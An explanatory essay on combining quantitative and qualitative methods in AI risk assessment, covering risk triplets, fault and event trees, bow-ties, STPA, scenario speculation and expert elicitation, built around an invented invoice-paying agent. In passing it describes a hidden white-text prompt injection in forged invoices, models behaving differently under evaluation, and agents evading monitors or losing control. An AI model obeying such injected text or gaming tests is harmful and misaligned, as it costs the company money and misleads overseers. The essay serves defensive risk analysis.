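# Combining quantitative and qualitative methods in AI risk assessment

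## What an AI risk assessment asks and why one method is not enough

An AI risk assessment is an attempt to work out what harm an AI system could do, how likely it is and how large it would be. Developers carry one out before they release a model, regulators read the results, and insurers need something similar before they can price a policy. The methods mostly come from older industries. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace them to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report that broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole. This method works when engineers can list the ways a plant can fail. A general-purpose AI model does too many things, in too many places, for anyone to write such a list with confidence, and the record of past accidents is short.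 So AI assessors write scenarios, run tests, question experts and make calculations, and much of the difficulty is in combining the results.

### The three questions

Specialists have had trouble agreeing on what "risk" means. Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee advised each author to choose a definition and explain it.

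The definition that much AI work has taken over is older than that talk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that anyone who asks about a risk is asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer is a triplet: a scenario $s$, its probability $p$ and its damage $x$. The risk is the whole set of answers,

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

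In an invented case, the payments example, a company lets an AI agent read and pay the invoices that arrive by email. Forgers send fake invoices to make the agent pay out money. The company's analyst groups the ways the coming year could go by the worst thing that happens in each, so that no outcome counts twice, and writes down some guesses.

| Worst event of the year | Chance | Loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
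|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays one or two forged invoices | 34% | $10,000 | 40% |
| A forger finds a layout that works and repeats it for weeks | 5% | $100,000 | 6% |
| The agent saves a forger's bank details under a regular supplier's name, and genuine payments go astray | 1% | $1,000,000 | 1% |

The last column adds up the chances from the bottom. Plotted against the losses, these totals give what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. Multiplying each chance by its loss and adding the products gives an average of $18,400 a year, though no single year in the table costs that amount. Six years in ten cost nothing, and one in a hundred costs $1 million. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "probability times consequence" and wanted "probability and consequence" instead, because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance.

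Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row for "other" scenarios and giving it a probability like the rest. They pointed out that there is always some evidence about that row's probability, because none of those scenarios has happened in the years of experience so far. That is a fair reply for reactors but a weaker one for AI, where there are few years of experience and the system changes with each new model.

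### Hazard and harm

Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in the *Queen Elizabeth*. In AI work, a hazard is a source of possible harm, often a capability of the model, such as skill at writing malicious code. Harm is the resulting damage, measured in deaths, money or some other stated unit. A scenario is the sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the harm, and analysts can draw it as a fault tree or another kind of diagram.

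The distinction matters because much published evidence covers only the hazard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

Suppose the company tests its agent on a benchmark of forged invoices and the agent pays one in every hundred. That figure describes the hazard. To estimate how much money the company could lose, the analyst also needs to know how many forgeries arrive in a year, how large they are, whether a clerk would notice and whether the bank would return the payment. A second company could run the same agent, with the same score, but face far less risk because a person has to approve every payment above $500.

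### Words, bands and figures

An assessor can state likelihood and damage in words, in ranked levels or bands, or in probabilities and amounts. The usual names for these are qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative estimates. A one-word verdict such as "moderate" or "critical" is qualitative, and the EU's code of practice for advanced models accepts it, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note. (European law itself builds on likelihood and damage. The code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, takes "risk" to mean the probability and severity of harm.)

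*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports both semi-quantitative and quantitative results. In the study, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave their reasons, then saw their peers' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) both had an average severity of 3.49, which is a semi-quantitative result. The panel's probabilities of a catastrophic outcome within five years, which are quantitative, were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The average severity ratings do not show this difference in catastrophic risk, which matters most here. It is unclear how real the difference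 is, because the intervals around the two probabilities overlap.

### Chance and ignorance

The analyst calculated a 40% chance of some loss by assuming that 50 forged invoices arrive in the year and that the agent pays one in a hundred. Even if both assumptions were exactly right, the company would lose money in some years and not in others, because the chance that the agent pays none of the 50 is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. Differences in outcome that would remain even with full knowledge are called variability, or aleatory uncertainty.

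But the one-in-a-hundred rate is itself a guess. If the true rate is one in 500, the chance of at least one payment falls to about 10%. If it is one in 20, the chance rises to 92%. Uncertainty about the rate is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains both kinds of uncertainty with a die. The next throw of a fair die is uncertain but the odds are known, whereas if the die may be loaded, the odds are uncertain too.

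Uncertainty about the rate and chance variation from year to year call for different remedies. Testing the agent on a few thousand more forged invoices would narrow the range of possible rates but do nothing about bad luck in a particular year. Better controls or insurance would help with that. Kaplan and Garrick kept the two separate in their arithmetic by treating the rate as a frequency and drawing a probability curve over its possible values.

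In AI, most of the uncertainty usually comes from ignorance. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons: there is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine a model's internals, and even developers have no blueprint of the system, because training produced it and nobody designed it part by part. They also warn that the simple calculation above treats forgery attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. Attackers learn from their failures, and a model that ignores this will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

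### Three kinds of evidence

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, sort the available evidence into experimental, historical and expert.

Experimental evidence comes from benchmarks, simulated attacks and controlled trials. Its main weakness is that test conditions differ from real use. A good test can establish that a capability exists, but it gives little idea of how often anyone will use that capability or what would follow. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for that report, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match. If the payments agent recognised the benchmark's forgeries as test material and took more care over them, the one-in-a-hundred figure would be too low, and repeating the test would make the figure more precise without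 correcting the error.

Historical evidence consists of records of things that went wrong, and these records are a biased sample. Most public databases of AI incidents draw on news reports, so they miss incidents nobody reported and, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out, over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that sudden and alarming events get recorded, while slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce anything to report. The bias also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how public excitement about AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect.

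A rising count can therefore mean more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how hard these can be to separate. They searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But some entries cover many cases. The estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, and most of those must come from three composite entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Neither the entry count nor the case estimate is a rate, because neither accounts for how many such conversations took place.

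The remaining method, expert judgement, can be used for nearly any question, including those with no data. Its weakness is that it measures only what experts believe. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming business as usual. The paper describes these figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Expert judgement is also not fully independent of other evidence. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed answers without test results or incidents to start from. If the experts have all relied on the same misleading benchmark, asking more of them will not help much.

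### Why assessors mix methods

Each method is incomplete on its own. A scenario gives the analyst something definite to estimate, but a detailed and convincing story can still be very improbable, and the analyst cannot tell how improbable from the story alone.

Estimating without scenarios also fails. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the outcomes. Its proposed solution is modelled on American terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to price attacks that have never happened. In 2024 it described a car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of radioactive caesium in the bomb and the wind speed and direction. An underwriter can do little with "terrorism" in general, but can use these details to look up which buildings would be affected.

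Monte Carlo simulation makes repeated random draws from uncertain inputs to combine many estimates into one distribution of results. More runs add no evidence, because the draws come from distributions that somebody had to supply, so Touzet and colleagues somewhat overstate its value when they list it among the ways of coping with scarce data. Bayesian methods do add evidence, by revising an earlier estimate in proportion to how well it predicted what then happened. Where data are scarce, that earlier estimate comes from experts. Ratings are quick and cheap and suit a first pass over a long list of risks, but they lump unlike risks together, which is one of the known faults of risk matrices.

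The methods therefore need each other, but analysts often use them separately. Touzet and colleagues found that most existing work treats scenario building and estimation separately, and that what analysts quantify depends more on which measurements are available than on which steps matter. Jackson and colleagues reported the same split a year later, describing scenarios that have no usable probabilities. The two papers give weaker support than two independent papers would, because Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray co-wrote both and the later paper builds on the earlier one. The explanation is still plausible. In the payments example, the company tests the agent's error rate on single forged invoices because this is simple to do. The fraud with the supplier's bank details takes months to unfold and fits no benchmark, so its estimate remains a guess, even though it accounts for $10,000 of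 the $18,400 average loss.

Researchers disagree about how closely to integrate quantitative and qualitative work. Touzet and colleagues want tight integration. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios and estimates to inform each other over repeated rounds, but see value in keeping the people who write the scenarios independent of those who estimate their likelihood. Keeping them independent seems right, if only because someone who has spent a month making a scenario plausible is badly placed to judge how likely it is. There is also no agreed way to weigh the different kinds of evidence against each other, which Jackson and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues both list as an open problem.

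There is also a case against combining them, or at least against publishing the total. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when officials use it to compare different kinds of risk or allocate money. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a number. The $18,400 average in the payments example also looks more precise than it is. It assumes a 1% chance of the bank-details fraud. At 5% the average would be $58,400, and at 0.1% it would be $9,400. The company's measurements don't rule out either probability.

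Describing a risk in words still involves a guess. An analyst who calls the fraud "unlikely" has made the same judgement as one who gives a number, but nobody can check it or add it to other estimates. Kaplan and Garrick went further and argued that probability is exactly the tool for people who lack data. They also opposed single-figure estimates, and the warning applies much more to those than to estimating in general. It does suggest that assessors should have a threshold for declining to give an estimate, and Mengesha and colleagues propose abstaining when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. A chance between 0.1% and 5% is a fiftyfold range, so under that rule the company's analyst may still estimate the probability of fraud, provided the estimate includes the range.

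## How scenarios and fault trees describe the path to harm

Before the company's analyst can estimate the probability of a fraud, someone has to work out exactly what must happen for the money to be stolen. Touzet and colleagues want a scenario to state the events that lead from hazard to harm, the conditions that must already hold, and the barriers that could interrupt the chain. Engineers have several standard ways of drawing such a chain, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts. The starting point affects what the analyst is likely to overlook.

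### Fault trees: backward from the harm

A fault tree starts with the harm, which engineers call the top event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, asks the same about each cause, and stops at basic events, which are not broken down further. Gates join the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, while an OR gate requires just one. Nuclear engineers did much to spread the method, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, became its standard manual.

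In the payments example, the top event $T$ is that the company's money goes to a forger. This can happen in two ways. Either a forged invoice gets past the email filter ($F$), the agent obeys it ($A$) and a human reviewer approves the payment ($R$), or the agent saves a forger's bank details under a supplier's name ($B$) and nobody telephones the supplier to confirm the change ($C$). With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or",

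$$T = (F \wedge A \wedge R) \vee (B \wedge C).$$

A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defines it by marking each basic event 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. This tree has five basic events, so there are 32 possible patterns, 11 of which lead to a loss. Most of the 11 include events that are not needed for the loss. A cut set is minimal if removing any one of its events prevents the harm. This tree has two minimal cut sets, $\{F, A, R\}$ and $\{B, C\}$. Finding the minimal cut sets is the qualitative part of the analysis, as *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains, and it needs no probabilities.

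Forged invoices have to get past three safeguards, but the bank-details fraud has to get past only two. The reviewer is not one of those two, because the invoices the company pays are genuine. Touzet and colleagues suggest that analysts use minimal cut sets to decide what to quantify first. The number of events in a cut set is only a rough guide to its likelihood, though, because two very unlikely failures can be less likely to occur together than three common ones.

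AI systems often have fewer independent safeguards than the diagram shows. Suppose the email filter runs on the same language model as the agent. One trick, such as white text on a white background stating that the invoice is already approved, might fool both, reducing the three independent failures to two. A fault tree can represent this by feeding one basic event into several gates, but only if the analyst knows about the shared model.

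It is also easy to get the gates wrong. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are that AI makes convincing fakes AND human oversight misses them OR micro-targeting reaches persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify the content. Because the tree has no brackets and AND normally binds before OR, amplification alone would be enough to destabilise the election. They surely did not mean that, and the tree is only an illustration, but anyone who put probabilities into it as written would calculate a far higher risk than the scenario justifies.

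Analysts must get the probabilities of the basic events from outside the tree. If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate gives one minus the probability that none of them happens. Analysts can estimate how likely a pump is to fail from its failure record, but for "the agent obeys a hidden instruction" they have at best a test score. Even engineers with better data than this have disliked the results. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986 because one early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success. Until then, NASA relied on qualitative methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists how each part of a system could fail and what would follow.

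### Event trees: forward from the first event

An event tree begins with one initiating event and follows it forward, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail. In the payments example, the initiating event is the arrival of a forged invoice. In its first rough calculation, the company assumed 50 forged invoices a year and a single error rate. Its analyst has since checked the mail logs, raised the number to 200 and estimated each safeguard separately.

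| What happens to the forged invoice | Share of those that get this far | Invoices a year |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops it | 80% | 160 |
| It passes the filter, but the agent refuses to pay | 90% | 36 |
| The agent obeys, but the reviewer catches it | 75% | 3 |
| The reviewer misses it and the company pays | 25% | 1 |

The last row is the product of the failures along the path:

$$200 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 = 1 \text{ wrongful payout a year.}$$

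That is an average. If each invoice is an independent attempt with a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one payout in the year is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%.

Each percentage applies only to the invoices that reach that step, and the steps are dependent. The filter and the agent remove clumsy forgeries before they reach the reviewer, so a test with average forgeries would make the reviewer look better than 25%.

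Event trees are good at showing the order of events and what each safeguard contributes. The company can see that halving the agent's error rate would reduce the risk as much as halving the reviewer's. But an event tree covers only what follows from its initiating event. The bank-details fraud may begin with an email about a change of bank rather than an invoice, so it needs its own tree. The branches also run in one direction, so the tree can't loop back to show a forger editing a rejected invoice and trying again.

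### Bow-ties: both directions in one picture

A bow-tie diagram puts a critical event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. The analyst then marks the barriers on each side. If the critical event is that the agent orders payment of a forged invoice, the filter is a barrier on the left, and the reviewer and the bank's recall of the payment are barriers on the right. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left are red-teaming (simulated attacks to find weaknesses), interpretability tools and limits on computing power. Plans for an internationally coordinated shutdown are on the right.

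The diagram makes it obvious when a threat has no barrier in front of it, but it also makes the barriers look more separate than they are. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI coding agent at work inside a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. The people who set policies and permissions there influence the programmers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring all at once. Over months, exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the same reviewers get more code to read. Each change is reasonable by itself, but the same pressure to work faster causes all of them, so the barriers weaken together.

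### STPA: harm without a broken part

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, event trees and bow-ties for their study but rejected all three. These methods trace an accident to the failure of some part, so they miss dangers that arise from how working parts interact. They also need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

The main alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA's four steps to AI. The analyst first decides which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could cause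 harm if they are wrong, mistimed or missing. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could come about.

For the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses and eight hazardous states. They drew three controllers (the safety team, the software engineer and the agent itself) above the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts the agent down after it has produced something harmful. This could happen without anything failing, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. The delay is realistic, since both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring systems that review an agent's session after it has ended.

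In the payments example, the fault tree shows that the bank-details fraud is possible, and STPA explains why it is so expensive. The agent updated a record on request, the reviewer approved a real invoice, and the bank paid the account on file. The only feedback that could reveal the fraud is a complaint from the unpaid supplier, which might take weeks to arrive. This delay lets one false entry grow into a loss of $1 million.

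Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a way of tracing how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. They found that reviewers tend to read the agent's explanation along with its code, and so end up checking whether the code fits the explanation. In the event tree above, if the payments agent attaches a note explaining why each invoice is valid, even a careful reviewer may miss more than 25% of the forgeries.

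Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts using this approach would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They had no operational data to confirm that any of the problems they found occur in practice, and they declined to rank them because a ranking based on public documents would look better grounded than it was. The functional resonance method also assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best, which would be false of an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors. STPA is a good way to find paths to harm that a fault tree would miss, but somebody still has to estimate how likely those paths are.

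### How finely to split a scenario

The analyst could divide "the agent obeys" into smaller steps: the agent reads the hidden text, treats it as an instruction, accepts the new account number and fails to compare it with the old one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives arguments for and against dividing steps this way.

Breaking the path to harm into small steps makes estimation easier, since an expert does not have to weigh several factors at once. It also shows which step matters most and where a safeguard or more research would help. Small steps also fit the available evidence, because most benchmarks test one narrow skill.

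The drawbacks of splitting a step into smaller ones are less obvious than the benefits. An expert who estimates whether "the agent obeys" draws on a general sense of how such attacks turn out, including ways that nobody has spelled out. Four explicit steps describe only one way, so the estimate leaves out all the others. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate each small step, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could actually happen. Each extra step also takes more expert time.

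Murray and colleagues begin with three quantities: how often someone starts the chain of events, how likely the chain is to be completed, and how much harm results. For deliberate misuse, they split how often the chain starts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts by each. In the payments example, 200 forged invoices might come from 20 forgers sending 10 each. The split is useful because AI could change the two numbers separately, by drawing in new forgers or by letting each work faster.

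Modelers split the attacker's chance of success into further steps until an expert can estimate each one and the model includes every way AI could make a difference. They avoid a split if it would make later steps depend on which route the attacker took, or if it would count the same failure twice. They also leave a step whole when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

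The rule against including steps that merely help the attacker is important because a long chain of plausible but unnecessary steps can make almost anything look safe. Suppose the analyst adds a step in which the forger first finds out the reviewer's name, and gives it a 50% chance. The estimate falls from one payout a year to one every two years, but if the forger doesn't need the name, the real risk has not changed.

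### Events that nobody has imagined

All of these methods depend on somebody thinking of the event. Systematic lists can help, as when Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack to get 560 possible cyber scenarios before choosing among them. But such a grid contains only combinations of the categories already on it. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model propose scenarios. They warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider and does not guarantee a complete list.

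In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Past data cover only the observed events. "Dark speculation" is their name for repeatedly imagining previously unimagined catastrophes and then estimating them.

In each round, a public or private agency writes one detailed scenario of a catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and what it would cost, while also revising their estimates for events that really occur. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes them with the scenario and starts on another.

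A formal model describes what this gains. Let $\hat\lambda_k$ be the underwriters' estimate of how often imagined catastrophe $k$ would happen in a year, and $\hat\xi_k$ their estimate of its average cost (the spread of possible losses matters too, but not for this result). An analyst who does no systematic speculation might still think of the catastrophe, with probability $\pi_k$. On average, that analyst's estimate of yearly losses is too low by

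$$\sum_k (1 - \pi_k)\,\hat\lambda_k\,\hat\xi_k.$$

If the bank-details fraud has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 million, and an analyst who looks only at past losses has a 20% chance of thinking of it, the shortfall is $0.8 \times 0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000$, or $8,000 a year. In the model, speculation helps most in the early rounds, before other analysts catch on, and should continue as long as another story is worth more than it costs to write and price.

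The main result is weaker than it looks. It measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk, and the model assumes that their errors in pricing losses average out to zero. Given that, the conclusion is close to arithmetic, because leaving positive numbers out of a sum makes the sum smaller. If underwriters consistently overestimate, each new story could make the total less accurate.

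Carpenter and colleagues consider the possibility that an alarming story with an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban a technology, a mistake that an analyst who had never heard the story would not make. Their safeguard is to separate the writers from the underwriters, who are then free to judge a vivid story very unlikely. This works if underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues assume this scepticism in their model but do not explain where it comes from.

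It also treats catastrophes as independent random events, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tend to cluster. It leaves out harm that builds up slowly, which is the kind that worries Carlucci and colleagues. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that a misaligned AI system might prefer harmful actions that people have not imagined. That would be a reason to keep some of the scenarios secret, although publishing them is part of the procedure.

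### Insurers and the car bomb

In the Atlanta car-bomb exercise, the precedent for dark speculation, insurers assume the attack has happened and estimate property damage, lost business and the medical costs of workers in the area. They don't estimate how likely the attack is. Dark speculation requires both estimates, and the exercise covers only the easier one.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government run an exercise for AI similar to the one for terrorism insurance. The terrorism exercise began in 2016 and became compulsory for all but small insurers a year later. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs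 the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, so an AI version would be cheap to try.

One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, and exercises about a single city or a few buildings don't prepare anyone to price that. Carpenter and colleagues answer that the damage would often be of a familiar kind. This is partly persuasive, since a hospital that loses its records for a week loses about the same amount whether or not the attackers used AI. They also point out that in 2001 people thought terrorism couldn't be insured, and that any policy for AI will have to grow in scale. Neither point shows that this policy would work at the scale required.

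They also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. An exercise in which insurers estimate only losses cannot do this, so the AI version would have to include probabilities as well. Insurers have much less practice estimating those for events with no history.

Part of the case for using underwriters is that having money at stake gives them an incentive to make such estimates accurately. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. For the largest scenarios, insurers would be estimating losses that they would never have to pay in full.

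### How a good story misleads

Detail makes a scenario easier to quantify but can also make it seem more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, which cannot be right because every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break. The break seemed more likely because the invasion gave a reason for it.

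In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found a similar effect when experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries including Canada. As they imagined how each outcome could come about, they raised their estimate of its probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were more susceptible than the dogmatic ones. These results weaken the case for scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence.

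The model of dark speculation does not account for these findings. In the model, a more detailed story only reduces the random error in the underwriters' loss estimates and never raises the probability they assign. Keeping writers and underwriters apart does not solve this problem, because the underwriters still read the story.

Lists of failures have a different weakness because they depend heavily on who writes them. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that each carried out an FMEA on the use of the same two antibiotics, and the teams' lists of failures barely overlapped. A hospital with only one team could not have known how much its list was missing.

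Two teams can work separately and compare their lists to get a rough idea of how many scenarios both missed. If each team finds 20 scenarios and 5 are the same, the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake gives an estimate of about $20 \times 20 / 5 = 80$ in all, of which the teams have found 35. The real number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the obvious ones. Shebl and colleagues also compared their teams' work with observation of the wards, the opinions of other staff and the hospital's incident reports, and an AI developer could do the same. Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams of writers and audits of how they choose their scenarios, because writers favour dramatic or familiar events and those close to their own field.

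Simple arithmetic guards against inflated probabilities. In an event tree, the chance of a whole path is the product of the chances of its steps, so it can never exceed the chance of any one step. The chances of the tree's mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%, and an analyst who lists them together will notice if they do not. Splitting the underwriters' task would also help. One person could read the full story and estimate only the loss, while another, who has not read it, estimates the chance of the general kind of event. For the payments company, the second person would estimate how likely a forger is to get any supplier's bank details changed in the coming year, without being told which supplier or how.

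## Getting probabilities from experts, forecasters and language models

In the payments example, the company's analyst assumed that the reviewer misses 25% of the forged invoices that reach them. So few have reached the reviewer that there is little data for estimating this rate, and the same is true of most steps in an AI risk scenario. The analyst could ask people who have seen similar frauds elsewhere. But in an ordinary meeting, the first confident answer tends to sway the others, and afterwards nobody can say where the number came from. Expert elicitation refers to procedures that guard against both problems.

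### Delphi and IDEA

The best known of these procedures is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts get the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, the experts revise, and the process repeats until the answers change little between rounds. The survey of 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was a three-round Delphi study. The method is slow. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report that three rounds usually take three to four months, and mention a US assessment of five nuclear plants that needed several hundred experts and took years.

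The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi, described in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues. Experts first research the question and answer it alone. They then discuss one another's answers and estimate again in private. A coordinator combines the second set of answers by a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to score emerging issues. The discussion served to share information and settle what words meant, and scores stayed anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

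For each quantity, the expert answers four questions. Suppose the company asks a fraud investigator to picture 100 forged invoices that have passed the filter and that the agent has agreed to pay, and to estimate how many the reviewer would approve. The investigator gives 10 as the lowest plausible number, 45 as the highest, and 25 as the best estimate. Finally, the investigator reports being 80% confident that the true number lies between 10 and 45.

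Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on a best estimate and adding a little on either side. Letting them state their own confidence is also meant to reduce overconfidence, but it means that one expert's range may be a 60% range and another's a 95% range. The coordinator therefore stretches or shrinks them all to the same level, usually in simple proportion. For a 90% range, the investigator's limits become

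$$25 - (25 - 10)\times\frac{90}{80} \approx 8 \quad\text{and}\quad 25 + (45 - 25)\times\frac{90}{80} \approx 48.$$

So the reviewer misses between 8% and 48% of the forgeries. About four forgeries a year reach the reviewer, so this one answer allows for 0.3 to 1.9 wrongful payouts a year, whereas the event tree had exactly one.

Stretching in proportion is only a convention. If the investigator's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best estimate, the 90% range would run from about 6% to 51%. The convention can also give impossible answers. An expert with the same best estimate who was only 50% sure of a range starting at 2% would end up with a lower limit below zero, and the coordinator would have to cut it off. (Simulation needs a full probability distribution, which analysts fit to answers like these.)

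A bigger worry is that the investigator's 80% ranges may not contain the truth 80% of the time, as the arithmetic requires. If they contain it only half the time, the resulting 90% range is far too narrow.

### Equal weights or tested weights

The simplest way to combine several experts' answers is to give each expert the same weight. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests the experts before combining their answers. As *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains, the experts answer the real questions along with test questions from the same field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For the payments company, one test question might be how many of last March's invoices the reviewer queried.

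An expert typically answers each question with a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time, and it should be equally likely to fall above or below the middle value.

| | Truth below the range | In the lower half | In the upper half | Above the range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
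| Investigator | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Auditor | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The accuracy score is the probability that an expert who judged uncertainty perfectly would do at least this badly by chance. It comes from comparing $2N\sum_i s_i \ln(s_i/p_i)$ with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where $N$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ are the observed shares and $p_i$ are the expected shares. The auditor's ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, which would almost never happen to an expert whose 90% ranges contained the truth 90% of the time.

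Cooke multiplies this score by an informativeness score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. Even if the auditor scored twice as high on informativeness, the investigator would get more than 99% of the weight. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study that used the method, notes that accuracy dominates by design and that experts below a cut-off get no weight. If the auditor thinks the reviewer misses half the forgeries, the average is about 38% with equal weighting and about 25% with Cooke's.

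Researchers dispute whether the weighting improves the answers. Scoring the combined forecast on the same test questions that set the weights would overstate its accuracy, so researchers use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the questions and scoring the result on the rest. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, left out one question at a time and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong.

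Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, set the weights with 80% of the questions instead. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Its accuracy on the questions held back was only about three-quarters that of equal weighting, but it scored better overall because its informativeness was about twice as high, a difference that *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes as very noticeable. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how much one values a narrow range. For AI risks, where a range that is too narrow may do more harm than one that is too wide, equal weighting seems a reasonable default unless the test questions are very good.

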